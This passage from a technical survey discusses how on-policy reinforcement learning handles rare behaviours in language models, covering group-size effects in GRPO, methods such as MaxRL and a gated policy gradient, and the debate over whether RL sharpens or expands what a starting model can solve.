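$$\frac{p_1}{p_3} \;\ge\; \frac{r_2 - r_3}{2\,(r_1 - r_2)}.$$

With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the right side is 4, so JSON gains on the correct sentence only when JSON is at least four times as common as the wrong sentence. A smaller gap between the best and second-best rewards raises this required ratio. Mei and Osband shrank the gap from 0.5 to 0.01 in simulations, and the escape time grew faster than 1/gap.

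Another experiment used a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The network was first trained to give one wrong digit for every image, for anything from 1 to 10,000 steps, and then given 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with the correct rewards. The longer the network was trained on the wrong answer, the worse the ordinary policy gradient performed at the end.

This trap needs at least three levels of reward. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, every failure gets 0, so no failure can score above average. Partial credit can give a model something to learn from when full success is out of reach, but it can also make it very hard for the model to move on from a second-best behaviour.

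### Waiting for the first success

With rewards of 0 and 1, the early part of a run is mostly waiting. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, analyse a model that has one prompt and two possible responses, one right and one wrong. Each time the prompt comes up, the model samples $b$ responses. GRPO changes nothing until a group contains both kinds, so the success probability stays at its starting value $p_0$ until then. The number of visits up to the first useful group follows a geometric distribution, with mean

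$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p_0)^b-p_0^b} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{b\,p_0}.$$

For $p_0 = 1/1000$ and $b = 8$, the first useful group takes about 125 visits on average. A training run usually visits each prompt once per pass through the data, so three passes would give only a 2.4% chance of at least one useful group for this prompt. The geometric distribution is memoryless, so after 100 visits without a useful group, the expected wait is still another 125. Half of all runs would produce their first useful group within 87 visits, but about one in seven would still have none after 250, so identical runs can differ a great deal by chance alone.

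After the first success, the waits get shorter. In the model of Phan and colleagues, a lone success among eight responses raises the log-odds of success by 0.33 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1, the success probability rises from 0.100% to 0.139%, and the mean wait for the next useful group drops from 125 visits to 90. Raising the probability to one half takes at most 21 useful groups. Halving the learning rate would double that limit to 42, but it wouldn't change the first wait, because no update happens until that wait ends.

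Phan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which problems share types of decision, so that learning on one problem can help with another. After three epochs, the policy trained with GRPO solved 99.1% of the easy test problems and 0.0% of the hard ones. Each hard problem required four decisions for which the starting policy did not favour the right choice. Their remedy is to show the model parts of a reference solution, which works by making successes appear sooner.

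The two-response model leaves out competition between rewarded behaviours. In that model, the right response never loses probability, so it always comes to dominate if training lasts long enough. When another behaviour also earns reward, a rare one can become less likely between successes, and whether it spreads depends on how often it succeeds.

### A puzzle world with a known base rate

For a real pretrained model, nobody knows exactly how rare a behaviour was in the training data or what the ideal behaviour is. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided both problems by writing all the training data themselves. Their models play text puzzles in a room whose exit is blocked by one or more obstacles, such as a locked chest. Two tools lie next to each obstacle, for instance a key and a hammer. Normally the default tool, here the key, works 80% of the time and the other does nothing. In a changed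 world, the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key produces the word "nothing" in both worlds, so one failure could be bad luck or a sign that the world has changed.

If the rule changes for 5% of chests, then after $k$ failures the probability that this chest is a changed one is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}.$$

This is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. When only one attempt is left, the hammer is the better choice if this figure is above 44%, so a player should try the key twice and then switch.

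The researchers generated 9 million games for each training set and used them to train small GPT models from scratch, with 6 layers and 10.7 million parameters. A scripted player in these games switched with exactly the probability that the world had changed. The trained models copied it closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning then made their choices more decisive, changing these rates to 10% and 77%. This moved the models towards the better choice in both cases, even though most rewarded games are won with the key and so could have reinforced using it after two failures as well.

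The researchers then made the switch rare by replacing most of the scripted games with games by a second player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, by which point switching was too late to help. They used seven levels of rarity, with the switch making up between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 of the decisions after two failures in the data. They trained ten starting models at each level and ran GRPO on each model with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts, for a total of 210 runs. Each run had 200 steps of 512 attempts, or 102,400 attempts in total, with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. An attempt earned 1 if the model left the room within the step limit and 0 otherwise.

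Most runs learned either all of the rules or none of them. The researchers tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its default tool, and counted a rule as learned if the model's probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 0.05. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine and 19 fell in between. A run is said to take off if it learns more than half of the rules. At the most frequent level, 21 of 30 runs took off, compared with 10 of 30 at the rarest level where any did. The same starting model could take off with one group size and fail with another.

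The switch did not spread in any of the 90 runs where the data showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. Training cut the small probability these models had given the switch by between a quarter and a half. The key kept earning rewards, and the hammer almost never appeared.

In one of the successful runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had been rewarded on other rules for a more general behaviour, trying the other tool after the first one fails, and this carried over. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the rules share one mechanism inside the model, so that every success on any rule strengthens it, but they haven't examined the models' internals to check. Whether a behaviour is too rare to learn therefore depends on the base rate of the broadest behaviour the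 model can generalise from, which may be much higher than the rate of a specific action on a specific prompt.

### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that one number, computed before training, predicts take-off well. For each problem $i$ they calculated $q_i$, the probability that a single attempt by the starting model switches at the right time and wins. With groups of $N$ attempts and each problem shown $r$ times, the expected number of groups containing at least one such win is

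$$D = \sum_i r\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^N\big).$$

They fitted a curve to 400 runs that linked this count to the chance of take-off:

$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1-\exp\!\big(-\exp(-5.75 + 3.47\log_{10} D)\big).$$

About 10 expected successful groups give a chance of one in ten, about 35 give even odds and about 80 give nine in ten.

The count depends on how a run divides its attempts. Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, the new behaviour helps on 5% of the problems, and 4% of the attempts on those problems use it and succeed. The table shows what the starting model would produce.

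| Attempts per group | Groups in the run | Groups where the behaviour pays | Successful attempts | Successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 205 | 193 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 205 | 153 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 205 | 74 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 205 | 20 |

The model succeeds equally often in every row. With groups of 4, nearly every success falls in a group of its own, while with groups of 256, each group contains about ten successes. On the fitted curve, a run with 193 successful groups is almost certain to take off, and a run with 20 has about a one in four chance. In the actual experiments with the most frequent switch, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

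It isn't obvious why groups should matter more than attempts. Without division by the standard deviation, ten successes in a group of 256 have a combined advantage of about 9.6, while a lone success in a group of 4 has 0.75. Summed over the runs in the table, the successes get a total weight of about 196 with the largest groups and 147 with the smallest, which would favour the largest. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that one success in a group already points the model towards the new action, so further successes add little, but they didn't test this separately. Adam and gradient clipping, which limit how much a step can gain from many successes at once, don't seem to explain the result, because the count of groups also gave the best predictions with plain gradient descent and with clipping switched off.

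Other tests ruled out two alternative explanations. Repeating problems helped, so the number of distinct problems was not all that mattered. Showing 400 problems eight times each, in groups of 256, raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 10 out of 10. Adding update steps did not help. When the same 1,600 problems were spread over four times as many steps, 6 of 10 runs still took off.

Repetition worked better than the formula predicts. With the number of groups held fixed, the formula predicts that about 6 of 10 runs will take off, however often each problem appears. Six took off when each problem appeared once or 4 times, 8 when it appeared 8 times, and all 10 when it appeared 32 or 64 times. The formula uses the starting model's chance of success, but when problems repeat, that chance rises during training. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on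 problems shown eight times and 2.5-fold on separate evaluation problems, so the models weren't just memorising answers. In runs without repetition, it had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value on the evaluation problems.

A larger budget also helps the behaviour spread, because it provides more groups. At the level where the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs took off with four or eight times the budget, close to the 15.1 given by the fitted curve. The researchers fitted the curve to their own results, so this match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a new task would be. For a switch ten times rarer still, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of taking off.

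Starting over wastes whatever progress a run has made. When the researchers split the same budget into 1, 2, 4 or 8 fresh starts, at least one attempt took off in 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 cases, respectively. When they continued runs that had failed to take off, 21 of 30 then did, compared with 9 of 10 runs of the same length from the starting model. That difference is small enough to be chance.

### How far the threshold carries over

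The figure of 35 groups comes from one recipe in one world. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the recipe in twelve ways and repeated seven of their tests under each, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original recipe. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct problems, but the number needed varied. Runs with a lower learning rate or plain gradient descent needed two to three times as many. A strong KL penalty, with $\beta = 1$, raised the number by about half. Gradient clipping and model size, from 1.3 to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference.

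Dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation also raised the requirement by about half. This is surprising, because the division gives a lone success in a group of 16 roughly four times as much weight, which might be expected to bring an earlier take-off. Part of the reason may be that it also gives more weight to other lopsided groups, including those in which the familiar action nearly always succeeds.

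The researchers fitted one model to all the settings except one, then used it to predict the one left out. The predictions worked for settings that lay between the others but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, so the researchers don't claim to predict the threshold for a new system. The models they trained all use a vocabulary of 108 words, face a single kind of conflict and train with GRPO. The researchers tried to extend the work to OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, but even its final version won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid actions, so they couldn't train it on the puzzles.

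If every prompt in the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero had called for a behaviour with a base rate of one in a hundred thousand, the run would have contained about 53 successful groups. The curve would put the chance of take-off at about 70%, but no experiment supports such a figure for a model of that size. The count is also harder to obtain for free text. In the puzzle world, the researchers could read off the exact probability of the few valid actions, even when it was as low as one in a hundred thousand. With free text, a developer would usually have to estimate the probability from samples, and a few thousand samples would probably contain no successes.

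*sGPO* proposes sampling about $1/p$ rollouts per group, which would mean groups of 25 in the example above. With the same rollout budget, this would produce about 131 successful groups, compared with 193 for groups of 4.

### Giving rare successes more weight

Another option is to learn more from each success. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method called MaxRL, which starts from the difference between two objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the success probability $p$, while maximum likelihood, the objective behind SFT, raises $\log p$, whose gradient is larger by a factor of $1/p$. The logarithm has a series expansion,

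$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Its gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL keeps the first $T$ terms, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by

$$w_T(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

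MaxRL makes a small change to GRPO. It divides the reward minus the group mean by that mean instead of by the standard deviation. With groups of $N$ rollouts, this amounts to keeping $T = N-1$ terms. The table gives the advantages in a group of 16, first for a success and then for a failure.

| Rule | 1 success | 8 successes | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus mean | 0.94 and −0.06 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |
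| GRPO | 3.87 and −0.26 | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| MaxRL | 15 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0 |

At $p = 1/1000$, MaxRL with groups of 16 rollouts makes the expected gradient about 15 times as large as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two-behaviour model at the start of this section, this cuts the time to get from 1/1000 to 1/2 from 1,013 units to about 72. Full maximum likelihood would take about 8. MaxRL is slower because $w_T$ can never exceed the group size, $T$. Unlike in GRPO, adding rollouts to a group therefore moves the objective closer to maximum likelihood.

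In the ImageNet experiment where REINFORCE made no meaningful progress, MaxRL came close to supervised training once it had enough samples per image. A second experiment trained a model of about 3 million parameters to solve mazes, using a million different ones. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat a standard method that used 128 rollouts but lacked the extra weighting, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

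MaxRL's advantage over GRPO takes time to show when data are scarce. On a fixed set of grade-school mathematics problems, a 360-million-parameter model trained with GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL was slower at first, but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes and finished higher. With the larger Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics tests. It also produced at least one correct rollout for a larger share of the training prompts, which is the kind of feedback needed to teach a rare behaviour. As published, MaxRL requires rewards of 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply directly where a scorer gives partial credit.

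Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, changes the weights according to how surprising each action was. The surprisal of an action is $\ell = -\log \pi_\theta$, which is near zero for an action the model almost always takes and 6.9 for one with a probability of 1/1000. The method multiplies each term of the policy gradient by a gate,

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{A\,\ell}{\eta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

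where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ a constant that Osband sets to 1. Osband calls the product $A\,\ell$ "delight". An action with a probability of 1/1000 and an advantage of 0.94 gets a gate of 0.998, and one that is equally rare but has an advantage of −0.94 gets 0.0015. For actions the model takes nearly every time, the gate stays close to one half.

The method therefore acts mainly by removing the influence of rare failures. It does much less to amplify rare successes, because the gate can't exceed 1 and is already about 0.5 for common actions. With a baseline of zero, Osband's formula gives a problem with success probability $p$ a weight of $p/(1+p)$, compared with $p$ in the ordinary gradient. Under the ordinary gradient, a problem that the model solves 99% of the time has 990 times the weight of one it solves 0.1% of the time. Osband's formula reduces that ratio only to 498, while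 MaxRL with groups of 16 reduces it to about 67.

Removing rare failures helps a model that is stuck on a second-best answer. Mei and Osband prove that, in the limit where the gate drops every action with a negative advantage, the time to leave the neighbourhood of a wrong answer grows only with the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer is than the best one. In the three-action example, the gated method escaped far sooner than the ordinary gradient. In the test with handwritten digits, its final error hardly depended on how long the network had been trained to give the wrong digit.

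The gate can also remove information that the model needs. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes the method as deliberately biased, meaning that on average it doesn't follow the gradient of the expected reward. Mei and Osband give an example where this does harm. An action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in another that is equally common, and a single parameter sets the action's probability in both. The ordinary gradient leads to the best policy, which is never to take the action and has an average reward of 0. The gated method settles at a probability of about 0.116, with an average reward of about −5.2. A language model shares its weights across all prompts, so the same problem could arise for a behaviour that is useful on some prompts and very harmful on others. Osband's experiments cover digit recognition, a task of reversing sequences of tokens and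 28 simulated control problems, so they don't show how often this would happen in a large language model.

Neither MaxRL nor the gated method shortens the wait for the first success. In the two-response model with groups of 8 and a base rate of 1/1000, the first success takes 125 visits on average under both MaxRL and GRPO. With a learning rate of 1, that success then cuts the next wait to 53 visits under MaxRL and 90 under GRPO. MaxRL skips any group with no success. The gated method halves the advantages in such a group, which has no effect when they are zero. If a fixed baseline makes them negative, the method can only push the model away from the responses it sampled. The MaxRL maze experiment began with a brief stage of supervised training so that the model's success rate would not start at zero.

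## Whether training can go beyond what the starting model could already do

When training makes a rare behaviour common, the model could already produce it, if only once in thousands of attempts. Researchers disagree about whether on-policy training can also teach a model things it could not do before. Some hold that it mostly sharpens the model, so that it finds on the first try answers that used to take many. Others hold that long or well-designed training expands the set of problems the model can solve. Sharpening raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, while expansion raises both, so most of the evidence comes from comparing pass@k before and after training.

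### An earlier dispute in machine translation

Researchers had a similar argument about translation systems trained with a reward for resembling a human translation. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that this training mostly makes already likely outputs more likely. On their account, it helps only where the system is already close to the right translation, and some of the gains may be unrelated to the reward. Without a baseline, even a constant reward can change a model, because each update reinforces whatever the model sampled.

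Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments on domain adaptation, where a system trained on one kind of text has to translate another. Reinforcement learning produced gains that a constant reward did not, so the reward accounted for some of the improvement. This left open whether a system could learn a translation it would almost never have sampled.

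### The evidence for sharpening

The current dispute dates largely from April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models (LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, using six benchmarks and values of k up to 1024. For programming and visual reasoning, they started from instruction-tuned or distilled models, because reinforcement learning straight from a base model is less stable on those tasks.

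The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9% at k = 128. On AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

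Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the results, in per cent, on 821 held-out problems of the same kind and on MATH500, which is easier.

| Training steps | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
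| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely changed overall and rose slightly on MATH500. Pass@256 fell later, and by step 450 the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 held-out problems within 256 attempts.

Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%. One reason may be that each problem got only about 230 rollouts over the run's 450 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts and that rate stays constant, there is a 41% chance that the run never produces a correct rollout for it. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the weights the model uses to solve this one.

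Changing the training recipe did little to help. Using 32 rollouts per prompt raised pass@128 slightly, although that run was shorter. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the variety of the base model's outputs reversed only part of the drop in pass@128, so a lack of variety explains only part of that drop.

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but they show that the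 base model's rare successes were mostly not lucky guesses.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the starting model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. With random sampling, the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But it already solved them on 23.5% of single attempts, so success was not rare enough to hinder take-off.

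Yue and colleagues found a different pattern for distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed the original at every value of k. The distilled model had learned from text that the original might never have produced on its own.

### Longer training

The runs that Yue and colleagues examined may have been too short. ProRL, a 2025 training recipe from researchers at NVIDIA, is the best-known attempt to test this. It modifies GRPO so that a run can continue for a long time without the model's outputs losing variety. It discards groups of outputs that all received the same reward, sets separate upper and lower clipping limits, and adds a KL penalty whose reference model it replaces from time to time. Its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned to reason at length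 from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it was not a base model. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the ProRL researchers showed that training expanded what the model could do on tasks where the starting model did poorly, namely puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's models with far more samples, using k up to 8,192 for mathematics and usually 1,024 or 2,048 for other subjects. They compared each trained model with its starting model, which they call the "base" model even though most of the starting models had already been distilled or instruction-tuned.

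| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, k = 256) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a problem on average once in 8,192 attempts, then nearly half the time only one of two sets of 8,192 samples will contain a solution. But chance produces gains as often as losses, so it can't explain why ProRL lost more than three problems for each one it gained.

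ProRL was still the better model for anyone who takes only a few samples. An early version raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 65.4%. On AIME24, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, while the number of problems solved within 8,192 attempts fell from 28 to 25.

The totals in the table leave out Reasoning Gym, where ProRL had its clearest gains. Wu and colleagues plotted those tasks separately and found expansion on some, including dice problems and one-dimensional pattern puzzles, and losses on others, such as working out family relationships. Expansion occurred on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeded in one attempt but solved steadily more problems as k grew. They suggest that the model could already do the parts of such a task and that training taught it to combine them.

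Format was another cause. The starting model often solved a puzzle but wrote the answer in a form that the checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters. Wu and colleagues made the checker more tolerant, which is why their Reasoning Gym results differ from ProRL's own. Some of the gain under the stricter checker therefore came from following the format better. A researcher studying mathematical ability would want to remove that effect, but for a developer who needs valid JSON, it is the purpose of the training.

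Wu and colleagues also compared SFT and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with each method. Over six benchmarks at k = 256, SFT gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. At k = 1 on MATH500, DAPO scored 85.0% and SFT scored 78.2%. This supports the claim that the training method itself affects coverage, although SFT also had written solutions to learn from.

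*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that each side is right about a different stage, because early training narrows the set of problems a model can solve and prolonged training expands it. Wu and colleagues saw only the narrowing in one DAPO run, where pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. That run may have been too short to reach a second stage.

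### The argument that training can't leave its starting point

Wu and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem that on-policy training can never raise the probability of a correct output if the starting model gives it a probability of exactly zero. The trained model therefore can't solve a problem that the starting model could never solve, no matter how many attempts it gets. As they acknowledge, a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the theorem needs a version for outputs that are merely very unlikely.

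Their second theorem considers an output with a starting probability of at most $\epsilon$, so small that training never samples it. Only penalties on other outputs can then raise it, and after $K$ updates its probability is at most

$$\epsilon\, e^{2\eta T K},$$

where $T$ is the output's length in tokens and $\eta$ the step size on the logits. Wu and colleagues conclude that the probability stays negligible, because any fixed multiple of $\epsilon$ vanishes as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. In a real run, $\epsilon$ is a fixed number and the multiple can be enormous. For a 20-token output, 1,000 updates and a step size of 0.001, the exponent is 40 and the multiple is about $2 \times 10^{17}$. The bound then rules out almost nothing. It also treats logits as independent, which leaves out transfer between prompts.

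The theory doesn't explain the lost problems either. Wu and colleagues describe the ideal result of training with the same formula Lambert derives, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this raises the total probability of correct outputs on every prompt, so pass@k should rise at every k. The losses must come from how real training approaches that ideal, with few samples and shared weights, and a better procedure might avoid them.

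### Cases in which training did expand

The clearest example of expansion comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, which trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a family of programming puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS. Before this training, the model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 training puzzles, it solved all 100. No success in 12,800 attempts implies an average starting success rate below roughly 0.02%, far lower than the rate of about one in four at which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already solved its problems. The result doesn't show that a model can learn from a reward it never earns, because earlier stages of training can make partial solutions more common, and the model can then build complete solutions from them.

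*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tries to explain why studies disagree by controlling what a model sees at each stage of training. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement on the task and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics and programming tasks fail the first condition because pretraining covers them heavily. This fits both the results of Yue and colleagues and the success on unfamiliar puzzles.

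*MATH-Beyond* (2025) tests models on mathematics problems that the starting models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved only a modest share of them, while models distilled on long reasoning from a stronger teacher solved many more, although the two groups also differed in other ways. Even the modest share may overstate what reinforcement learning added, because a starting model can miss a problem by chance. If its success rate on a problem is 1 in 2,000, it has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, but it would still have a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 1,024 without further training.

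### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* by varying how much the starting model had learned. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with GRPO (in groups of 32), SFT, or SFT followed by GRPO, on GSM8K-style problems.

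Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early, raising pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. From 10 billion pretraining tokens onwards, it beat SFT with one written solution per problem and matched SFT followed by GRPO, even though the model trained only on its own attempts.

Pass@32 rose as well, so direct reinforcement learning from these copies produced expansion by Bansal and colleagues' definition. When GRPO followed SFT, they saw sharpening instead, with pass@1 rising further but pass@32 falling slightly. They attribute this to SFT having already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left reinforcement learning little to discover. SFT itself had raised pass@32 considerably, so GRPO narrowed the model relative to the SFT stage but not relative to the original copy.

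Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening results largely from the earlier SFT stage. This doesn't explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, whose models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still narrowed at large k. Liu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen2.5 models had seen question-and-answer text in pretraining, which could have had a similar effect to SFT. It may also be that 32 attempts are too few to show the narrowing.

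The early successes were also unreliable. For copies with less than 10 billion tokens of pretraining, changing only the random seed caused some runs to fail to improve, and the 18% figure comes from runs that worked. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, the reward on validation problems reached only about 10%, all of it from a small bonus for correct formatting. GSM8K pass@1 barely rose and pass@32 got worse. This failure couldn't be detected from the reward on the training problems, which was nearly the same in failed and successful runs.

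On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning improved every copy but stayed behind SFT followed by GRPO. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, started from a higher score but gained no more from training than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining helped much more than increasing the model's size, and direct reinforcement learning then matched SFT.

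Bansal and colleagues found that training with 64 rollouts per prompt reached about the same final accuracy as training with 5. They trained OLMo2-1B either on easy problems, which it solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts, or on hard ones, which it solved in at most 8. The larger groups of rollouts needed fewer training examples and the smaller ones needed less computation, especially on the hard problems. This agrees with the finding of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues that small groups make better use of a fixed budget. However, many of the hard problems may have been far easier for the model than a behaviour it produces once in a thousand attempts.

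SFT lowered the average score on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. But SFT widened coverage more than reinforcement learning did when good data were plentiful. With about 23 written solutions per problem instead of one, SFT alone beat reinforcement learning at k = 8 and k = 32.

Bansal and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. At each step, they computed one update from reinforcement learning and one from SFT, both from the same weights but with separate optimizers, and applied the average. The combined method preserved general abilities and had the highest pass@32 for every copy of the model among methods that used one written solution per problem, but its pass@1 was lower than with either method alone. It is not purely on-policy, because the SFT update can supply solutions that the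 model would rarely sample.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Pass@32 and pass@1024 measure different things. Suppose a starting model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a set. After training, it has a 50% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 32 | 48% | 60% |
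| 128 | 92% | 60% |

A researcher who stops at 32 attempts would report expansion, and one who continues to 128 would report that the model had lost two fifths of the problems. Both would be right about what they measured. The results of Bansal and colleagues stop at 32 attempts, about where the curves of Yue and colleagues begin to cross, so the two sets of results may conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

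Guessing makes large values of k less informative in mathematics. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A base model that answers more erratically could benefit from this. To reduce the effect of guessing, Yue and colleagues removed the 12 AIME24 problems that seemed easiest to guess and got similar curves for the other 18. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test. Wen and colleagues (2025), whose work Wu and colleagues discuss, count an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and reinforcement learning looks better by that measure.

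The comparison loses its meaning at astronomically large k because, as Yue and colleagues note, even a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. If "could already do" means a probability above zero, every language model can already solve every problem. The phrase is useful only with a sampling budget, and for training the natural budget is the number of rollouts in the run. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) follows this principle by counting a problem as newly solvable only if the sampling budget is the same before and after training.

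### A lower bound on the cost of finding a good output

The experiments leave open whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the dependence on the starting model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that within a certain framework it can't. They measure coverage by comparing the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\pi^{*}_{\beta}$, the policy that best satisfies the reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

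$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any output, so a high value means poor coverage. For one prompt with rewards of 0 and 1 and a base rate of $p$, Lambert's formula gives

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

The coefficient is about $1/p$, unless $p$ is so small that the penalty outweighs the reward. The opening brace in the Bologna example has a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so its coefficient is about 10,000.

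The theorem concerns algorithms that reach a good policy for every problem with a coefficient of at most $C^{*}$. Let $Y$ be the number of possible outputs and $d$ the number of adjustable parameters. With rewards scaled to a maximum of 1, any such algorithm either has to score at least $Y/8$ outputs, which is hopeless for text, or has to draw a number of samples of at least

$$c \cdot \min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^{*}\right\},$$

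where $c$ is a constant. When $d$ is large and $\beta$ small, the last term is the smallest, and the number of samples must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient.

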